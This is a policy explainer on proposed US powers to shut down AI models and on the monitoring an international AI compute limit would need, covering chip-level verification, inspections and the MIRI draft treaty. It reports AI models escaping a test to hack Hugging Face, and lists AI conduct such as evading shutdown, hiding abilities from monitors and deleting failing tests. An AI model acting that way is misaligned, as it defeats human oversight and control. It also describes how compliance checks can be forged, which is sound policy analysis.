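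Some people suspect that the June order to Anthropic was retaliation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated it, and the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. But officials also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which suggests that they were not worried only about Anthropic, although OpenAI received a request rather than an order. The government could have addressed much of the suspicion by publishing its reasons.

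Anthropic's refusal protected privacy where the law did not, but this protection is weak because the Pentagon can look for a supplier that will allow what Anthropic refused, and Anthropic can change its terms. A law requiring a warrant for purchased location records would bind every agency, whichever model it used.

### The proposed powers

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. The Homeland Security Secretary could order a shutdown after any of these events:

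- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage
- it hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The last of these is very broad. A programming assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, although the Secretary's response must be proportionate. But the list leaves out people misusing a model, so the Act probably would not have covered the weakness in Fable. It also excludes events during structured testing. OpenAI was testing its models when they attacked Hugging Face, so it could argue that the Act did not apply to the incident the Act's sponsors cite. The government would reply that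 the models had left the test.

Another clause would require a company to be able to suspend any account, user or "use pattern" that it or the Secretary identified as risking such an event, breaking the law or violating the company's terms of service. To suspend use patterns, the company would have to monitor how people used the model. The Secretary could order a suspension only after one of the listed events. The company would have to notify affected users where practicable, but only the company could appeal.

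Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. According to PolicyRisk, the bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or limit the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could lapse after about 45 days. A final order would generally last up to 90 days, but the Secretary could renew it. Wilful violations could bring up to ten years in prison. The bill would also override some state AI laws. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that the bill was still in committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

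In the Senate, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a third version. It would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court, according to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). As of mid-September, the senators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have.

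Anthropic wrote its own draft AI bill and circulated it to lawmakers. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the bill would let the government stop a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend a model.

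| Measure | What triggers it? | Who decides? | Is a judge involved? | How does the order end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 directive | The department's view of the risk to national security | Commerce Department | Not beforehand; limited grounds for a later challenge | When the department withdraws it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A listed incident that has already happened | Homeland Security Secretary | Only afterwards, if the company asks an appeals court within 60 days | No end date |
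| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | Not needed to issue an order; the government can sue to enforce it | After about 45 days, or up to 90 if final, with renewals |
| Senate draft | The government judges a model unsafe | The government; details unsettled | The company can go to court | Not published by mid-September |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent threat above a fixed level of harm | A judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Yes, beforehand | Not reported |

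Anthropic would be one of the companies regulated by the law it drafted, and its draft would almost certainly have prevented the order that shut down Fable. That doesn't make the draft wrong. Requiring a judge's approval would protect a small competitor as much as Anthropic, and days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with safeguards against political favouritism. But "imminent" is a very demanding test for a model that can help design a pathogen. A judge may not consider the danger imminent until someone is about to use the design, when switching off the model would no longer help.

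The draft also lets AI companies pay the outside evaluators who would warn the government, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. An evaluator who wants to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient.

### Acting first or asking a judge first

Lieu argues that an emergency power is needed because AI incidents move too fast for ordinary procedure. *AI models are escaping their cages*, an article on his website, says that OpenAI's models roamed the internet unchecked for four days. A two-week hearing would have come too late. A company may also hesitate to switch off a product that earns billions of dollars a year, while a government would not lose those sales.

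Besides speed, identifying the models responsible was a problem in that incident. Hugging Face reported the attack a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. An official cannot order a model switched off before anyone knows which model it is. The AI Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report an incident, which is far too slow if the purpose is to stop an attack in progress.

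Critics also fear that a shutdown could itself cause harm. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026) makes this claim in its title, and an article in CyberScoop warns that fixing the problem of rogue AI agents "won't be that simple". If hospitals and power companies rely on a model, a mistaken order could hurt people who had nothing to do with the incident. The bill partly addresses this risk by requiring the Secretary, when writing the rules, to consider the danger to critical infrastructure and milder steps, such as slowing the system down or moving users to an earlier version.

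The argument for having a judge review a shutdown order first is that an official acting alone may be wrong, or may want to punish a company, and a judge can ask for the evidence before the damage is done. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, a company would have to obey the order while challenging it. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request would fail automatically if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The company could then go to the appeals court, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling.

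American surveillance law offers a compromise. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorise the wiretapping of a suspected foreign agent without a court order, but must apply to the surveillance court within seven days. Congress could similarly let an official stop an AI model immediately, but make the order lapse after a week unless a judge extended it. Under that rule, the government would have had to show a judge its evidence against Fable by 19 June, a week before it let anyone use even Mythos again.

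## How much monitoring would an international limit on AI need?

The amount of monitoring depends mostly on how low the limit is. A limit on only the largest training runs would need a register of AI chips and inspections of big data centres. A limit low enough to stop AI from improving would also cover university laboratories, and governments would probably have to restrict research and keep track of researchers. No such limit exists, and nobody has publicly tested the methods for checking compliance on a full-size training run.

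A government can shut down only the companies it has power over. If one country stops its laboratories, those in other countries can carry on, so people who want a limit usually want a treaty. Rival governments will sign one only if each can check that the other is obeying it.

### Bostrom's argument for watching everyone

The best-known argument for far-reaching monitoring comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls (useful inventions) and grey ones (mixed blessings), but the urn may also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His argument has six steps:

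1. Some future invention may let a few people cause mass destruction with common materials. Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.
2. A few people would use it even at great cost to themselves. If one person in a million belonged to this group, there would be about 8,000 of them.
3. Threats of punishment don't deter such people. Secrecy fails because other scientists rediscover the method, and nobody can remove glass and metal from the world.
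4. Only states that watch their citizens closely enough to intercept every attempt could then prevent disaster. Bostrom calls this preventive policing.
5. A single country that refused to do so would endanger all the others, so the world would also need a way to compel it.
6. Such a system takes years to build, while the danger might arrive within days. Governments might therefore have to build it before they know they need it.

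To show what preventive policing could involve, Bostrom describes a "freedom tag" that everyone wears around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI looks for suspicious activity. Officers review whatever the software flags and can send police or a drone. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of the world's economic output. Encryption would no longer protect anyone, because the cameras would record what people typed and what appeared on their screens.

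Bostrom doesn't recommend building this. He chose the Orwellian name on purpose, leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, and doesn't judge whether the benefits of such surveillance outweigh the dangers overall. But he thinks the hypothesis is a reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, and that nobody should be confident it is false. He also warns that even an unused system creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could switch it on. His practical suggestions are much narrower, such as background checks in some biology laboratories and identity checks on customers who buy biotechnology supplies.

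In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) replied to an early version of the paper. He doubted that technology was making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too heavily on governance. Bostrom partly concedes the second point, because a world government captured by a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. Surveillance could also turn some of the people it humiliates into the attackers it is meant to stop.

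False alarms are another problem. If the software wrongly flagged one wearer in 100,000 each day, officers would have to review about 80,000 innocent people daily. Bostrom expects the public to accept very harsh measures after the loss of several cities, including jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. That prediction about frightened voters doesn't show that the measures would be right.

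The argument supports universal monitoring only when the dangerous act requires no scarce materials or equipment. Real nuclear bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so inspectors can watch a limited number of facilities instead of everyone. Training a frontier model is similar in this respect because it takes thousands of specialised chips. At least for now, an international limit could therefore be checked much less intrusively than by monitoring everyone.

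### How inspectors could check a training run

Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a way to detect forbidden training runs without showing inspectors the model or its data. (Chinchilla is an AI model that DeepMind trained.) It would work like this:

1. Governments record every AI chip as it leaves the factory and keep a directory of owners.
2. At random moments, built-in software on each chip copies the part of the model's parameters, or weights, that is in the chip's memory. The owner keeps the copy, and the chip records a cryptographic hash of it.
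3. The owner also keeps a transcript of the training run, which includes the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random, look for signs of tampering and collect the hashes.
5. For each hash, the owner must produce a transcript that accounts for those weights. A computer that both sides trust, with no outside connection, reruns short stretches of the training to see whether one saved version really leads to the next.
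6. The same computer checks whether the run broke the rules and reports the result. The owner's data never leaves it.

Inspectors need to examine only a sample of the chips. Suppose the limit is 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations, and a company with 100,000 chips secretly trains a model past it. The company then keeps about 4,000 of them working on the model for another year, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second. If each chip saves a snapshot about once every ten days, a randomly chosen chip has slightly less than a 4 per cent chance of holding evidence of the violation. Inspectors who check 60 chips over the year have about a 90 per cent chance of catching the company.

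Smaller runs are much harder to find because they use so few chips. Inspectors would have to check about 24,300 of the company's chips a year to catch a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could detect runs of around 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world if there were ten million chips. More chips would require more inspectors. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

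The scheme exempts personal computers. Shavit thinks policing what people do on their own machines would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". He accepts that the scheme therefore doesn't cover small models, or copies of large ones that have already spread.

Several parts don't work yet. The hardest is proving that a transcript is genuine, since researchers have already fooled earlier versions of the test. Chips also can't reliably distinguish AI training from other large computations such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to run without the logging software. Older chips may lack the necessary security features. And a government that suspected a chipmaker of helping a rival might fear that its chips contained a backdoor for turning the logging off.

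### The draft agreement of November 2025

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have written a treaty that would go much further. MIRI works on the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt that could last for decades. People could keep using existing AI systems. The main limits are as follows:

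- Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Further training of an existing model would have a limit of 10²³.
- For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, the developer would have to give officials supervised access to all its code and data and use only approved techniques. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing.
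- Runs below 10²² operations would need no permission.
- Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a registered facility under continuous monitoring. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000.

The table converts the cluster limit into hardware that people and organisations own.

| Owner and hardware | Power in H100s | Over the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist with one RTX 4090, a powerful gaming card | About one-third | No |
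| University department with two servers of eight H100s | 16 | No, exactly at the limit |
| The same department with a third server in the building | 24 | Yes |
| Small company with one server of eight newer B200 chips | About 18 | Yes |
| Princeton University's cluster, announced in 2024 | 300 | Yes, by 19 times |
| Microsoft's estimated purchases of Nvidia chips in 2024 | About 485,000 | Yes, by 30,000 times |

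A hobbyist would need 48 of those gaming cards to reach the limit, so the draft leaves ordinary computer owners alone. But it covers many university groups and small companies that are far from the frontier, and as chips improve, a single server is enough to exceed the limit.

A registered owner would have to report the location and serial numbers of its chips, and get approval before moving them. Large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands. Smaller clusters might have to move into a bigger facility, and their owners would use them remotely. A hospital that had bought its own machines to keep patients' records in the building would then have to process those records off site.

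The limits on research would intrude more on individuals. The draft would restrict work on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites, and on improved AI chips, but not medical or other specialised AI research. Officials would decide which of the restricted work to ban. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the banned work. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

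One precedent they cite, the US export control on encryption, is weak support for the idea because encryption spread abroad anyway and a federal court ruled against the control in the Bernstein case. An American ban on publishing training methods would face the same free-speech challenge. The closest case on nuclear secrets, over a magazine's 1979 article about the hydrogen bomb, did not settle the question because the government dropped the case.

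The draft's defenders can reply that a halt cannot work without these limits. If researchers keep finding ways to train the same model with fewer chips, developers will eventually be able to train it without exceeding a limit on chips.

### Why the monitoring would have to grow

Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep restricting the same level of ability, the cluster limit would have to fall just as fast, from 16 H100s to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. After three years, a computer with two RTX 4090 cards would exceed the limit, and after four years, a computer with one would. In Shavit's scheme, the 60 yearly checks at one company would grow to about 14,600 after five years.

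The real decline may be slower for small machines. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the measured improvement appears only at large scale, and that small models have gained far less. If they are right, it would take longer than four years for a gaming computer to matter. The decline would still continue, though, and a single discovery can speed it up suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought about two years' worth of progress at once.

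This leaves a government that wants a lasting limit with two unpleasant choices: monitoring smaller and smaller computers, or restricting the research that makes small computers powerful. MIRI's researchers choose to restrict research, partly because they think monitoring consumer computers would be wrong and perhaps impossible. Their draft treaty also lets the head of its technical body lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the governing council approves it.

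Training across scattered sites also makes monitoring harder. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens, using up to 112 H100 chips spread over three continents. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the run used about 6 × 10²² operations, six times the level at which the draft would require permission. The chips were in groups of eight, and each group on its own would fall under the cluster limit. The draft counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster, but inspectors would have to find the network first.

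That model was tiny compared with frontier models, and slow internet connections still make scattered training inefficient. Scattered training is therefore a minor worry for a limit of 10²⁶ operations, but already a serious one for a limit of 10²⁴.

Monitoring would be far more personal if it had to cover the use of AI as well as training. The draft mostly avoids this because its authors judged in August 2025 that existing models could not do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. If a finished model can do AI research by itself, stopping new training runs is no longer enough. Inspectors would also need to know what people were asking the model to do, so a treaty body would have to control something like the conversation monitoring that AI companies already do. A later agreement is therefore likely to be more intrusive.

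### Checks that reveal less

The simplest way to protect privacy is to inspect only large sites. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with as few as 10,000 AI chips. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. At full speed, 10,000 chips of the kind in Shavit's example would need about 116 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, but only 28 hours for 10²⁴. Inspecting only sites that large or larger would therefore help considerably to enforce a high limit, but very little with a low one.

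Inside a site, inspectors can learn a lot without reading any data. A sensor on the power supply shows roughly how hard the chips are working, which inspectors can compare with the work the owner has declared. A network tap, a device that copies or measures traffic on a cable, shows how much data the chips exchange. Training usually needs much faster connections between chips than answering users does, so inspectors could require cables that are fast enough to run existing models but too slow to train large new ones. This difference in connection speed is smaller for newer training methods, in which a model spends much of its time generating practice answers.

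*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, combines such methods in six layers. One layer uses security features inside the chips, others use separate devices attached to them, and the rest depend on people, including whistleblowers. If one layer fails, another may still detect cheating. An engineer who reports a secret project can reveal things that no sensor would detect, without any monitoring of the engineer's colleagues. But whistleblowers are least likely to come forward in the countries that punish them most severely.

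Other methods would give an inspector a yes-or-no answer about a specific job. A chip could sign a certificate describing the work it has done, using the same kind of protected hardware as confidential computing. Or the owner could commit to a record of the job in advance, and a neutral computer could rerun random parts of it, as in Shavit's scheme. A zero-knowledge proof would reveal the least, because the inspector would learn only that the job obeyed the rules.

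These methods are at very different stages:

| Method | What the inspector learns | How far testing has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Visits, cameras and seals | Which chips are present and whether someone has moved them | Routine at nuclear sites; no AI treaty uses them |
| Power and activity records | How hard the chips are working, and sometimes the type of job | Researchers have tried it on ordinary users, who were not trying to hide anything |
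| Network taps | How much data the chips exchange | Network engineers use taps every day; no public test against a state that cheats |
| Signed certificates from chips | A description of the job | Some of the hardware exists; people with physical access have broken similar protections |
| Rerunning parts of a job | Whether the declared run is genuine | Tests on small models; some forgeries succeeded |
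| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Only that the run obeyed the rule | Tests on very small models; far too slow for large ones |

The zero-knowledge method is still far from practical for large models. In 2024 Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues presented Kaizen, a system that took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a model with 10 million parameters. GPT-3 was 17,500 times larger, and training a model takes many thousands of steps. Rerunning samples is closer to being useful. In 2023 Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud tested an improved version on small language models and caught all the forgeries that earlier researchers had published, but a government with a large budget could invent new ones. Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies they describe have yet to be built or stress-tested.

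The older methods at the top of the table may be enough for a first agreement. The IAEA already relies on more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, along with visits. A treaty that covered only the largest data centres could start with similar equipment and add cryptographic checks as they improve.

### What "Pacing the Frontier" asks for

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. More than 1,200 had signed by the next day, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Willison counted 1,324 signatories by 2 August, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

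The statement doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. Zvi Mowshowitz stresses this in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and strongly supports the request, though he would go somewhat further. The signatories worry that AI will soon speed up AI research while competition stops any company from pausing alone. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar point after his company's models broke into Hugging Face. "We may have to pace the rate of AI development," he told a podcast, as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

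In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on AI laboratories to set up a pacing agreement among themselves immediately. The laboratories would still need a way to check on one another, and a voluntary agreement would not bind any that refused to join.

The employees' request for "tools" leaves the important privacy choices open, because the word could mean power meters at a few dozen data centres or a register of everyone who owns a server. Bostrom's argument for preparing early, that nobody can build a reliable system during a crisis, applies here too. So does the objection that a system kept ready for an emergency can also be misused.

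### Who would control the inspectors?

The states that run the monitoring might use it for their own purposes. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would at first be the only members of the governing council, and each could veto its decisions. The vetoes would protect the two governments from each other, but an Indian university that needed both countries' approval for a week's work on three servers would have no vote, and a Chinese researcher would not be protected if her own government wanted a reason to question her. The draft also allows chips that the council could disable remotely if it could not verify how their owners were using them.

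Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the tracking of chips and researchers, but they argue that the present course is more dangerous. The first group to control a superintelligence, which could be as small as one to ten people, might gain unmatched power. As safeguards against abuse, they suggest narrow legal powers, shared control and openness. Their argument is strong if superintelligence is close and a treaty is the only alternative to a race. Someone who doubts either of these may see a permanent inspection system run by two rival powers as the larger danger.

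Bostrom proposes a safeguard he calls structured transparency. Several independent parties would have to agree before a monitoring system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. For AI, inspectors from several countries might have to approve a closer look at a data centre, and a routine check might return only a pass or a fail.

Limits built into monitoring equipment are safer than promises about how officials will behave. A power meter doesn't let an inspector read anyone's prompts, whichever government he works for. But if he has access to all the training data, he can read any medical records or private messages in it, and the people affected have to trust him not to.
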